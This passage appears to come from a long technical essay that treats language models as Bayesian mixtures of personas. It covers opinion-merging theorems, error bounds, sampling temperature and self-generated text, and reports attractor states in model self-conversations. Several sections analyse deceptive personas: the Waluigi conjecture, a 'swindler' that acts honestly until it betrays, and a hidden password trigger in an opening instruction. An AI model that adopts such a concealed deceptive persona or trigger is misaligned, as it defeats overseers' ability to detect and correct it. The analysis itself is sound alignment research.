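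$$d_n = \frac{\mathrm{E}_P\big[\,|Z - Z_n|\;\big|\;x_{1:n}\big]}{2\,Z_n}.$$

The numerator goes to zero because the text so far determines $Z$ more and more closely. The denominator tends to $Z$, which is positive with $Q$-probability 1. Informally, if the rest of the text will hardly change the ratio between the two readers' probabilities, the readers must already agree about almost everything that is likely to follow.

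Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, find this proof elegant but unintuitive, and offer another based on bets. Suppose one reader is certain that the text comes from the previous section's persona A, who opens 60% of replies with "certainly", and the other is certain that it comes from persona B, who does so 40% of the time. They will accept an even five-dollar bet against each other on each opening, with the first reader betting on "certainly", because each expects to win a dollar per reply. By the law of large numbers, each is also certain that their winnings will average a dollar per reply in the long run. They can't both be right, so each is certain of something that the other considers impossible, and absolute continuity fails. Miller and Sanchirico show how to construct such bets from any disagreement that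 keeps recurring and stays above some fixed size.

### A condition that works in one direction

The theorem guarantees agreement only on texts that are possible under $Q$. In one of QuantEcon's exercises, a narrow reader believes that a coin lands heads less than half of the time and considers all such rates equally likely. A broad reader considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The narrow reader rules out everything the broad reader does, and also rules out rates above one half. The distance between their forecasts equals the broad reader's current probability that the rate is above one half. With more tosses, this distance goes to 0 if the true rate is below one half, so the forecasts merge, and to 1 if the true rate is above one half, so they move further apart.

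Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that ideally rational agents can polarize even when they share an infinite stream of evidence. With personas, this can happen when one reader's list of possible personas lacks the one who is writing. A reader with the full list learns to predict that persona, and if it differs enough from the others, the two readers' predictions end up far apart.

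The condition is also close to necessary. Pomatto and colleagues prove that if $P$ gives every finite text positive probability and its forecasts merge with $Q$'s, then $Q$ must be absolutely continuous with respect to $P$.

### Merging with a persona that nobody identifies

A mixture meets the condition automatically. The mixture $p$ is a weighted average, so it gives any event $A$ a probability of at least $w_k\,p_k(A)$. An event that is impossible under the mixture is therefore impossible under every persona with positive prior weight. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) calls such dominance "a strong form of absolute continuity". It follows that if persona $k$ writes the text, the mixture's forecasts of the whole future converge to that persona's forecasts with probability 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies the theorem this way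 to any countable collection of sources. Unlike Doob's theorem, this result does not require the sources to be distinguishable.

Lock-in on the persona that is writing implies merging, because the distance between the mixture's forecasts and persona $k$'s is at most $1-w_k(n)$. Merging can occur without lock-in, as in the earlier example of a coin that is biased only on its first toss. There the posterior stays at 2/3 forever, but the forecasts are exactly right from the second toss on.

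A comment on the LessWrong post *Understanding the merging of opinions* describes two readers, Alice and Bob, who hear Charlie report the results of his coin tosses. Every report is "heads". Alice starts with 40% on a fair coin with every toss reported, 40% on a coin that always lands heads, and 20% on a fair coin whose tails Charlie doesn't report. Bob starts with 40%, 20% and 40%. Both soon nearly rule out the first hypothesis, which leaves Alice favoring the coin that always lands heads by two to one and Bob favoring selective reporting by the same odds. The commenter offers this as a case outside the theorem, but Alice and Bob forecast the reports identically from the beginning, because the last two hypotheses predict the same reports and each reader gives them 60% in total. They disagree only about the coin, and further reports can't resolve that disagreement.

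A reader's predictions can approach those of the true persona even if the personas differ in what they might do and the reader never learns which one is writing. Suppose that an honest clerk and a swindler have equal prior probability, and that the swindler writes exactly like the clerk until he commits a betrayal. With probability 1/2 he never does. Otherwise he does so at the first reply with probability 1/4, at the second with probability 1/8, and so on. If the clerk is actually writing, then after ten honest replies the reader still gives the swindler a probability of 33.4%, and this never falls below one third. But the reader's probability that a betrayal will ever occur has dropped from 1 in 4 to about 1 in 3,100, because a swindler who has stayed honest for ten replies will probably stay honest.

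### The total cost of not knowing the persona

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem gives no speed. For a mixture, a short argument limits the total error over a text of any length. Write $D_t$ for the KL divergence of the mixture's forecast for token $t$ from persona $k$'s forecast, given the text before it. When persona $k$ is writing, $D_t$ is exactly the amount by which token $t$ raises the log likelihood ratio on average. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, build their main proof on this identity. Adding up the tokens gives

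$$\mathrm{E}_k\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_t\Big] = \mathrm{E}_k\!\left[\ln\frac{p_k(x_{1:n})}{p(x_{1:n})}\right] \le \ln\frac{1}{w_k}.$$

The inequality holds because the mixture gives every text at least $w_k$ times the probability that persona $k$ gives it.

*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) credits the result to Ray Solomonoff's 1978 work and extends it to countable alphabets. If a persona has a prior weight of one in a million, the total expected KL divergence between its predictions and the model's is at most 13.8 nats, however long the text and however many other personas are possible. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the square of the total variation distance by half the KL divergence, converts this into a limit on the number of errors. A next-token forecast that is off by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.02 nats,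 so the expected number of such errors is at most 691, even over an infinite text. The expected number of forecasts off by more than 0.5 is at most 28. The bound does not determine when these errors occur, and some may come very late.

Hutter shows that when the persona recites a fixed text, the probabilities that the mixture gives to wrong tokens add up to at most $\ln(1/w_k)$ over the whole recitation. Using the mixture's best guesses also adds relatively few errors. If someone who knew the persona would expect to guess 10,000 tokens wrong, Hutter's bound allows the mixture about 11,080 wrong guesses at a prior weight of one in a million.

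These figures are averages, so the error on an unlucky text can be larger. Lattimore and colleagues prove that, with the same prior weight, the total KL error stays below about 332 nats in at least 99% of texts, whereas the average alone would guarantee only 1,382. They also show that their bound is close to the best possible, using an example in which the reader must decide between a fair coin and a source that produces only ones. A long accidental run of ones makes the reader confident of the wrong source, as the alternating coin did in Corielli's model, and the reader's loss on the next zero is then very large.

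The bound also applies from any point in the text, with the true persona's current posterior probability replacing its prior weight. A reader who gives the true persona even odds can expect at most 0.69 nats of further error. If a misleading passage has lowered that probability to one in a million, the limit is again 13.8 nats.

### Near forecasts and forecasts of the whole future

Kalai and Lehrer (1992), in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*, distinguished strong merging from weak merging, a distinction that matters as soon as the personas form a continuum. Strong merging, the conclusion of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, means that forecasts of the whole infinite future converge. Weak merging requires convergence only for the next $k$ tokens, for every fixed $k$. Noguchi (2015), in *Merging with a set of probability measures*, notes that checking the forecast for the next token is enough.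 Game theorists mostly work with the weak version, because players who discount future payoffs have no use for information about the infinite future.

Suppose again that the reader starts with a smooth prior over every possible rate of "certainly", and that the true rate is 0.6. The reader's forecast for the next reply converges to 0.6. But the persona gives probability 1 to the event that the long-run rate is exactly 0.6, while the reader gives it probability 0 at every stage, because no single rate ever has positive weight. The total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future therefore stays at 1.

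This has a counterpart in finite conversations. After 100 replies, the reader's remaining uncertainty about the rate hardly affects the forecast for the next reply, but it greatly affects the forecast of how many times "certainly" will occur in the next 10,000. Someone who knows the rate can forecast that number with a standard deviation of 49, while the reader's is about 490.

The total error is no longer bounded either. Hutter shows that for a family with $d$ unknown parameters, it grows roughly like $\tfrac{d}{2}\ln n$ after $n$ replies. This is slow enough that the average error per reply still goes to zero. With a single unknown rate, going from 100 to 10,000 replies adds about 2.3 nats to the total.

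Weak merging guarantees less than merging, but it is possible with far more sources. A single prior can weakly merge with every source of independent, identically distributed tokens and, according to Noguchi, with every Markov source, in which the next token depends on some fixed number of previous ones. No prior weakly merges with every source, and Noguchi gives an exact condition for which sets of sources are possible. The condition uses conditioning rules, each of which sorts all possible histories into finitely many classes, for instance by their last two tokens. A prior can weakly merge with every source in a set exactly when there is a countable family of such rules that, from some point on, approximates the next-token probabilities of each source as closely as one likes.

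### How slow merging can be

Kakutani's criterion determines whether two readers merge when each is certain of a different source of independent observations. Neither reader learns anything, so their forecasts can converge only if the sources do. Suppose the readers are certain of different bell-curve sources from the previous section, one centred at 0 and the other at $2/m$ for the $m$-th observation. The product of the affinities is positive, so each distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the other and the readers merge strongly. QuantEcon calculates that after 100 observations the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is 0.08, so they then predict almost alike.

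With centres at $2/\sqrt{m}$, the product is zero. After 100 observations, the forecasts for the next one are again only about 0.08 apart, and they keep getting closer, but the distance between the forecasts for the whole future stays at 1. Someone who looked only at the next forecast could hardly tell the two cases apart.

Readers who do learn can also take a long time to agree. QuantEcon describes two people who watch the same coin. The sceptic's prior is Beta(1,8), which gives heads an average probability of 11%, and the optimist's is Beta(8,1), which gives 89%. Both priors cover every rate between 0 and 1. After $n$ tosses their forecasts for the next toss differ by $7/(n+9)$, or just over one percentage point after 600 tosses. Their forecasts for the whole future sequence differ much more. In a simulation with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, the total variation distance between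 those forecasts was 0.99 at the start and still 0.23 after 600 tosses. It shrinks roughly like $5.85/\sqrt{n}$, so it would take about 340,000 tosses to reach 0.01.

(Strictly speaking, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not cover this simulation. It guarantees merging on almost all texts that the sceptic or the optimist expects, and both give probability zero to a long-run rate of exactly 0.65. QuantEcon relies on a different result there, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which both posteriors approach the same bell curve.)

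To test the theorem under its own assumptions, QuantEcon also drew 80 coins from the sceptic's prior. The average distance was 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. The coins for which it fell most slowly landed heads less than 0.4% of the time. The optimist's prior gave such coins so little probability that it took many tosses to outweigh it.

### Two copies with different opening instructions

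Two readers with arbitrary priors have no reason to come to predict alike. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997) proves that if two people's priors over sequences of zeros and ones are drawn at random, under a very loose definition of random, there is no chance that they will come to agree even on the next digit. Miller and Sanchirico explain that a prior amounts to a separate forecast for every possible history, and if those forecasts are unrelated, agreeing about the past doesn't make two people more likely to agree about the future. Absolute continuity therefore requires the priors to share a great deal of structure.

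Two copies of the same language model do share such structure. Suppose one copy is given an opening instruction that points to persona A, the other is given one that points to persona B, and both then read the same text. If the openings affect only the weights of the personas, and not what each persona would go on to write, the two copies are mixtures of the same components. As long as neither opening reduces any weight to zero, each copy's distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the other's, and their predictions merge with probability 1 on text drawn from either distribution.

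For the "certainly" personas, let the first opening put A at 99% and the second put A at 1%, and let A write the text. If the evidence arrives at its average rate of 0.081 nats per reply, the shares develop as follows:

| Replies read | A's share in the first copy | A's share in the second copy | Gap between forecasts for the next reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | 0.196 |
| 57 | 99.99% | 50% | 0.100 |
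| 113 | 99.9999% | 99% | 0.002 |

By Solomonoff's bound, the misleading opening costs the second copy at most 4.6 nats of expected error in total, against 0.01 for the first.

The forecasts merge, but the openings leave a permanent difference in the log odds. Every reply adds the same evidence to both copies, so the first copy stays 9.2 nats ahead however long the text. This difference still affects how many replies it would take to reverse the odds if someone else took over the writing. After 113 replies from A, the second copy would need about 57 replies in B's style to return to even odds, and the first would need about 170.

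Two readers of the same text can keep predicting differently forever if their openings ruled out different personas. In the simplified version of Andreas's encyclopedia, suppose one copy of the model starts from a proposition in the A set and another from a proposition in the B set. If an A-type author writes everything after that, the first copy becomes certain that only A propositions will follow. The second copy has ruled out an A-type author, so it settles on an O-type author and keeps giving a B proposition a probability of one half, however long the text gets. If an O-type author writes the text instead, both copies settle on the O-type author and come to predict alike. Language models normally give every token some positive probability, so in practice an opening is more likely to make a persona very improbable than impossible, and the difference between the copies then disappears slowly.

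The effect also lasts if the persona treats the opening as a standing rule. Suppose both copies are certain that the writer is the same obedient assistant, but one opening tells it to begin 60% of its replies with "certainly" and the other tells it 40%. If the assistant always follows the instruction, the copies disagree about every reply, however much text they share. If each copy gives some weight to the possibility that the assistant ignores the instruction and uses the other rate, the text can correct the copy with the wrong figure. Whether the opening's effect fades depends on whether the model treats the opening as evidence about the writer or as a rule the writer follows.

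Copies that have merged can still have hidden differences. One opening might include an instruction to answer with a poem if the user ever types a certain password, while the other doesn't. If both copies assign the password a very low probability, their forecasts of the whole future are close from the start, because total variation weights a disagreement by its probability of coming up. A user who knows the password can still reveal the difference at any time by typing it. The same applies to the swindler with a share of one third.

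Differences between readers fade more easily if the hidden source can change during the text. Lee, in *Merging of Forecasts in Markov Models*, considers observers who forecast a hidden state that moves according to a Markov chain. If the chain is ergodic, which roughly means that its starting state eventually stops affecting its current state, any two forecasts merge, even if the observers disagreed about the distant past. Once an opening has dropped out of the context window, it has no direct effect, since both copies then receive identical input.

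All these results concern copies that read the same text. In two separate chats, each copy also reads its own earlier replies, which its opening influenced, so the two texts can diverge starting with the first reply.

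## Where does a model's own output lead its belief?

The theorems so far assume that someone else wrote the text the reader is given. But a chatbot writes much of its own context, and its words count as evidence about the persona just as a user's words do.

### A fair game between personas

Suppose the model draws each token from its own forecast without adjusting the probabilities. Token $x$ then comes up with probability $p(x\mid x_{1:n})$, and it multiplies persona $k$'s share by $p_k(x\mid x_{1:n})/p(x\mid x_{1:n})$. Averaging the new share over all possible tokens gives

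$$\sum_x p(x\mid x_{1:n})\,\frac{w_k(n)\,p_k(x\mid x_{1:n})}{p(x\mid x_{1:n})} = w_k(n)\sum_x p_k(x\mid x_{1:n}) = w_k(n).$$

The forecast cancels, so the average new share equals the old one. Each persona's share is therefore a martingale, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game, and it converges for the same reason as in Doob's proof. In that proof the share was a martingale only from the reader's point of view, because the real writer could be anyone, whereas here the text is actually drawn from the reader's forecast.

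Sampling token by token from the mixture gives every text the same probability as picking one persona at random, according to the prior weights, and having it write the whole text. If the personas are distinguishable, the posterior converges on the one picked, so the chance of ending in a given persona equals its prior weight. If they are not, the posterior may settle on a mix of personas, but each persona's posterior weight, averaged over many runs, still equals its prior weight.

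Once a conversation is under way, the current posterior replaces the prior. If a user's opening messages have brought the "certainly" persona A to 80%, and the model writes everything after that, 80% of the possible continuations end up settled on A and 20% on B. On average, the model's own writing doesn't shift its belief toward either persona, but it does turn an undecided belief into a decided one without any new information from outside.

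### Low temperature tilts the game

Developers often adjust the forecast before drawing from it. At temperature $T$, the program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier, and at a temperature near zero the program almost always picks the likeliest one. The model still updates the shares as if the personas had written the text at temperature 1, so the forecast no longer cancels in the calculation above and the shares are no longer martingales.

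For the "certainly" personas, the chance of ending in A can be worked out exactly:

| A's share at the start | Chance of ending in A at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | Near temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 100% |
| 77% | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| 88% | 88% | 96% | 100% |

The leading persona gains here because the two are equally predictable. But low temperature can favour a persona with less weight if it is more repetitive. Suppose persona C has 40% of the weight and opens every reply with "certainly", while persona D has 60% and chooses evenly among ten openings that include "certainly". The forecast gives "certainly" 46% and every other opening 6%. Near temperature zero, the model always writes "certainly", which multiplies C's odds by ten each time, so after two replies C's weight is above 98%.

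### The Waluigi conjecture

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, published in March 2023, Nardo conjectured that the outcome is lopsided for a different reason. In Nardo's example, a prompt has a chatbot declare that it hates croissants. This fits both a character who really hates them and one who secretly loves them but is hiding it from an oppressive regime. Nardo calls the first character a luigi and the second a waluigi, after Luigi's mischievous counterpart in Nintendo's games.

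Nardo gives several reasons to expect the waluigi to have real weight. People tend to write down rules in places where others break them. Once a prompt has specified a character in detail, reversing its traits takes little extra information. Stories also commonly pair a hero with an opposite. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The chatbot starts as a mixture of luigi and waluigi.
2. Some behaviour, such as praising croissants, is likely for the waluigi and very unlikely for the luigi.
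3. Since the forecast is a weighted average, this behaviour is somewhat likely for the chatbot at each step.
4. If it ever occurs, the luigi's share permanently drops to almost nothing.
5. No behaviour is likely for the luigi and very unlikely for the waluigi, because the waluigi is pretending to be the luigi.
6. The mixture can therefore collapse to the waluigi but not to the luigi, and a long enough conversation ends with the waluigi.

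Nardo links the contrast between steps 2 and 5 to the asymmetry of the KL divergence. Suppose the luigi replies A except for one B in a million replies, while the waluigi replies A or B equally often. Evidence for the luigi grows by 0.69 nats per reply when the luigi writes, while evidence for the waluigi grows by an average of 6.2 nats per reply when the waluigi writes. A single B contributes 13.1 nats. If the luigi never replies B, the waluigi's KL divergence from the luigi is infinite.

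As evidence, Nardo cites published conversations in which Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, turned rude or rebellious and never switched back. But people shared these conversations because the chatbot had misbehaved, so the sample favours ones that ended badly. The conversations also can't isolate the effect of the chatbot's own output, because the users were writing throughout.

The post also argues that training on human ratings won't remove a deceptive waluigi, because the character gives the answers that raters want. One commenter objected that this is no reason for the waluigi to become more likely relative to the luigi. Text that both characters are equally likely to write doesn't change their relative odds in the mixture.

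### Why B may never come

Steps 1 to 5 can all be true while step 6 is false. A commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* showed this with a simple case in which the luigi always says A, the waluigi says A or B equally often, and each starts with a probability of 50%. Every A doubles the odds in favour of the luigi. After $n$ of them, the waluigi's probability is $1/(2^n+1)$, and the chance that the next reply is B is half of that. This chance shrinks so quickly that the probability of B never appearing is one half.

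This follows from the martingale property, since the waluigi started with half the weight. The asymmetry in step 5 affects only how each character wins, with the luigi making many small gains and the waluigi one large jump. From even odds, one reply raises the waluigi's share to 100% with probability 1/4 and lowers it to 33% with probability 3/4, so its expected share stays at 50%.

Nardo conceded that the commenter was probably right about the mathematics, but replied that training would have eliminated a waluigi this careless. The remaining ones would behave perfectly until a particular phrase triggered them. Such a waluigi resembles the swindler of the previous section, and further good behaviour doesn't distinguish it from a luigi, so the luigi's share settles below 1 (another commenter suggested 0.8). Even so, if the model writes the whole text at temperature 1, the chance that it ever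 misbehaves can't exceed the waluigi's prior weight.

### The argument from finite memory

Another comment restored Nardo's conclusion by limiting the model's context window. Suppose the window holds ten replies, and the waluigi says only B after its first B. When the window contains ten A's, the waluigi's share is 1/1025, and it can't fall lower however many earlier A's have dropped out. Each new reply therefore has at least a 1/2050 probability of being B, so a B must eventually appear. If the first ten replies are all A, the first B takes another 2,050 replies on average. After that, every window contains a B, and the luigi can't return.

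The conclusion follows from these premises, but how much it matters depends first on the size of the window. Each additional reply in the window roughly doubles the wait, so with a window of 30 replies the wait is about 2.1 billion replies. One commenter recalled that such collapses seemed to happen sooner than GPT-3's window would explain, which suggests that forgetting was not the main cause.

The argument also assumes that the model treats every window as the start of a text. Suppose instead that the model allows for the window starting anywhere in a conversation of 1,000 replies. A waluigi would probably have revealed itself before most of these windows began, so ten A's now leave it a share of about two in a million. The wait is then much longer but still finite.

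The assumption that B is irreversible matters most. If the waluigi keeps choosing A or B at random after its first B, it eventually says A ten times in a row, after 2,046 replies on average. The last B then drops out of the window, and the luigi is possible again. The model alternates between the two characters indefinitely and spends about half its time in each state, in line with the even prior.

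Finally, the waluigi must be the only trap. Nardo later wrote that "the waluigi transitions aren't inevitable", because a luigi can also fall into other states that are nearly impossible to leave, such as repeating one word forever. If each reply has a 1 in 500 chance of starting such a loop and a 1 in 2,050 chance of being B, the loop comes first about 80% of the time. Finite memory guarantees that the model eventually leaves the luigi, but where it goes depends on the relative rates of these transitions.

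### Should a model count its own words as evidence?

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, argue that treating self-generated text like any other evidence can lead a model to false conclusions. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model can correctly infer the prize's location from the expert's choice. But when it has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in that box, although the true probability is one half.

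Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which means that an action carries no information about the hidden facts that would normally have caused it. Suppose a user writes the word $x_1$, the model writes $x_2$ and the user writes $x_3$, and let $\theta$ stand for whatever is hidden from the model. The belief should then be

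$$P(\theta\mid x_1,\mathrm{do}(x_2),x_3)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(x_1\mid\theta)\,P(x_3\mid\theta,x_1,x_2).$$

Ordinary conditioning would also multiply by $P(x_2\mid\theta,x_1)$, the evidence from the model's own word. The intervention leaves that factor out, but $x_2$ still matters for interpreting the user's answer to it.

They also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that counts its own choices as the expert's multiplies the odds that an arm is the best by six whenever it plays that arm. A loss divides those odds by only three, so even a losing play doubles them. In three runs of 20 rounds, this imitator played a wrong arm 19 times in the first, finished mostly on another wrong arm in the second, and found the best arm in the third.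 When it treated its choices as interventions instead, it ended up mostly on the best arm in all three. The martingale property does not prevent the error here, because the payouts come from the real machine, not from the mixture.

For personas, whether a model should treat its own output as evidence depends on whether that output determines the fact in question. Ortega and colleagues note that if opening a box determined where the prize was, the choice would be good evidence of the prize's location. Similarly, a model writing fiction makes the narrator a sailor by writing that he is one, and it couldn't keep the character consistent if it ignored its own words. But its words are not evidence about facts that the character would know and the model does not. A model that has written "it's measles" in a doctor's voice has reason to continue as that doctor, but no new reason to believe that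 the patient has measles. A mixture learned from human text doesn't separate these two inferences, because human doctors usually have grounds for what they write.

The difference is small when the user's messages are informative about the hidden facts, and large when they are ambiguous. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the model acts, an expert then shows what they would have done, and the model is scored on the probability it gave to the expert's action. The expert must know the hidden facts and be able to respond to the model's mistakes. Recorded text can't replace the expert, because it no longer applies once the model makes a different choice from the one recorded. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

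### Models in conversation with themselves

Researchers can observe how self-generated text affects a model by connecting two copies of it and giving them no task. Each copy reads the other's messages as if they came from a user, but the same network writes both sides of the conversation.

Anthropic had two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other and reported the results in the Claude 4 system card (May 2025), which describes the model's testing. The opening prompts were minimal, for example "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the two copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then moved on to profuse gratitude, followed by spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or near-empty messages. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness"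 appeared an average of 96 times per transcript and "eternal" 54 times, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not intentionally trained for it. An attractor is a state that a process tends towards from many starting points. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions in automated safety tests that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. But when the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically with thanks and without the spiritual phase. The end state therefore depends partly on forcing the conversation to continue past its natural close.

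A frequent ending does not by itself show that the model's output pulls its belief in one direction. Without such a pull, an ending that occurs in 90% of runs had a 90% chance under the mixture at the beginning. To demonstrate a pull, researchers would have to estimate the persona shares early in many conversations and show that one persona's share rises on average. The forgetting argument doesn't apply, because 30 turns normally fit into a current model's context window.

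#### Later models and other set-ups

Anthropic repeated the test for the Claude Mythos Preview system card (April 2026), with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The bliss state appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from models of the 4.5 generation or later. Exchanges of single emoji ended 66% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's conversations and 57% of Opus 4.6's. Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended in circular discussion of why they couldn't conclude. Consciousness was the dominant topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's.

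Other experiments complicate the claim that the bliss state has disappeared. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran conversations of 60 messages and used a language model to classify their phases. Four of the seven models (Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) reached the bliss state in the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The result for Sonnet 4.5 conflicts with Anthropic's, possibly because Lopez-Sola and colleagues count a phase of "symbolic compression" as bliss, and that phase may include exchanges that Anthropic puts in other categories.

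The set-up can affect the result more than the choice of model. Korpman (2026), in *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 showed spiritual behaviour in 5% of two-copy conversations but scored 98% when a single copy wrote a monologue. Later models had much lower monologue scores, 12.5% for Opus 4.7 and 3.5% for Opus 4.8. In mixture terms, a dialogue and a monologue are different openings that give the personas different starting weights. A measured frequency of an end state therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up.

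Different models' conversations have characteristic endings. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and converted the messages into vectors representing their content and style. The conversations started in a shared region, then moved apart by model. For every model listed, the average squared distance from its endings to those of the nearest other model was at least 1.5 times the spread of its own endings. The pattern remained when both copies had a neutral role, and selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended in similar regions.

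*models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), a post from the MATS research programme, describes some of these endings. Two copies of GPT-5.2 talking to each other drifted towards designing systems and procedures. When the conversation started on climbing, they ended up repeating the same sentence about gym grades. An instruction not to design frameworks or decision trees delayed the drift towards design, but a branching decision scheme had appeared by turn 22. Keeping that instruction and also asking for a conversation about climbing worked better, although the copies then analysed climbing technique like engineers diagnosing a fault.

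The same post follows OLMo, an open model with published training checkpoints. At one checkpoint from the stage where the model imitates example replies, all the conversations got stuck repeating two messages word for word. Training on preferences between replies then made the conversations more varied. Late in reinforcement learning, four out of five conversations ended in short meditative phrases. With only five conversations per checkpoint, the percentages mean little, but the changes suggest that post-training strongly influences where a model's own text leads. The word-for-word loops are also an example of the other traps Nardo concedes.

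#### What could drive the drift?

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) compares the bliss state to a game of Chinese whispers with AI-generated pictures, which usually ends in caricature. In Ko and Geiping's summary, each copy of the model returns a slightly intensified version of the other's positive tendencies, and the effect compounds.

A mixture of fixed personas sampled at temperature 1 can't amplify a persona's share in this way, because the share stays the same on average. Sampling at a low temperature could amplify it, as could a network that departs from Bayes' rule. It's also possible that the belief doesn't change, and a single persona answers every message a little more warmly than the message it received. If each reply were 10% warmer than the last, the thirtieth would be about 17 times as warm as the opening message. This persona would seem merely friendly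 with an ordinary user, because the user's replies wouldn't escalate. The transcripts are consistent with all three explanations.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested whether the effect carries over to other questions by placing finished conversations before harmful requests. The share of safe answers rose in every model that had room to improve, and it rose more after conversations that had reached the bliss state. However, the bliss and non-bliss conversations came mostly from different models, and for DeepSeek V4 Flash, harmful requests also succeeded less often after a conversation about arithmetic. The improvement may therefore come from long, calm conversation in general, without the model taking on a spiritual persona.

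When a different model writes the other half of the conversation, the text no longer comes from a single mixture, and each model receives outside evidence. Ko and Geiping found that mixed pairs ended on average 23.6% closer together than the same two models did when each talked to itself. On a scale where 0 means a model keeps its usual ending and 1 means it moves all the way to its partner's, Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, which is Haiku's most distinctive habit. The models also moved a good deal in other directions, so the endings were not simple averages.

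## What happens when no single fixed persona fits the text?

The convergence theorems for a single writer assume that the writer is on the reader's list of personas. People who type into a chat window rarely exactly match any character a model has learned, and they may also change as they write. Statisticians call the first problem misspecification, meaning that the source of the text is not on the list. Bayes' rule still gives a posterior in that case. Depending on the source and the list, the posterior may concentrate on a false persona, keep switching between personas indefinitely, or shift towards ever more complicated personas.

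### The closest persona wins

Let $q$ be the source of the text, again with independent observations. The average evidence per observation for persona $a$ over persona $b$ is

$$\mathrm{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{p_a(x)}{p_b(x)}\right] = D(q\,\|\,p_b)-D(q\,\|\,p_a),$$

so the log odds drift towards whichever persona has the smaller KL divergence from the source. On a finite list with a single closest persona, that persona's share tends to 1.

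A source that opens 55% of its replies with "certainly" favours A, just as the earlier source at 45% favoured B. Its divergence is 0.005 nats from A and 0.046 from B, so a reader who starts from even odds reaches 99% for A after about 113 replies on average. The reader then expects "certainly" 60% of the time. Solomonoff's bound would limit the total error if the mixture included the true writer. It doesn't, so every further reply adds another 0.005 nats of error, and the total grows without limit, reaching about 51 nats after 10,000 replies.

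Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved a general version of this result. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside a set that Berk called the asymptotic carrier, which may contain more than one point. Shalizi describes this set as the hypotheses closest to the source in KL divergence, among those the prior supports. Berk's proof required independent observations and strong restrictions on the likelihoods. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much larger families. In their version, the posterior's speed of convergence depends on how complex the family is and how much prior weight lies near the best approximation.

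The persona that is closest in KL divergence need not be the one a person would call most similar. Suppose a source insults the reader in 1% of replies, one persona does so once in a million replies, and another does so in 10%. The ruder persona is closer, with a divergence from the source of 0.071 nats against 0.082, even though the polite one looks like the better match. Each polite reply favours the polite persona by only 0.1 nats, while each insult favours the rude one by 11.5. The belief therefore ends on a persona ten times as rude as the source. Because the evidence for that persona comes only from rare insults, it takes about 60,000 replies before the odds favour it in 99% of texts.

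Shalizi uses the KL divergence rate to extend Berk's result to text in which each part depends on what came before. If a group of personas can't get close to the lowest available rate, its share tends to 0. The lowest rate also limits how far the reader's forecasts can be from the truth, so a list of false personas can still predict well if one of them is nearly right.

In Shalizi's main example, no persona is closest. The source writes blocks of 1s of even length, separated by blocks of 0s of any length. The reader considers Markov sources with a memory of any fixed length. None of these can reproduce the text exactly, because a long run of 1s can fill any fixed memory and hide whether the block's length so far is odd or even. But a longer memory always allows a better fit, so with a suitable prior, the combined share of all sources with a memory of $k$ symbols or fewer tends to 0 for every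 $k$. The reader's forecasts become correct in the limit, even though the reader keeps shifting belief to more complicated sources.

These results also require at least one persona to have a finite divergence rate. In Andreas's encyclopedia, a proposition from outside both sets would have zero probability under all three types of author, so Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. A model that gives every token nonzero probability avoids this.

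### When two personas fit equally well

If the source says "certainly" exactly 50% of the time, A and B have the same divergence from it. Each reply adds or subtracts 0.405 nats with equal probability, so the log odds make a random walk. They don't stay near zero, because after $n$ replies their standard deviation is 0.405 times the square root of $n$. A reader who starts from even odds is therefore almost certain of one persona most of the time:

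| Replies read | Chance that one persona's share exceeds 99% | Average number of changes of leader so far |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 3 or 4 |
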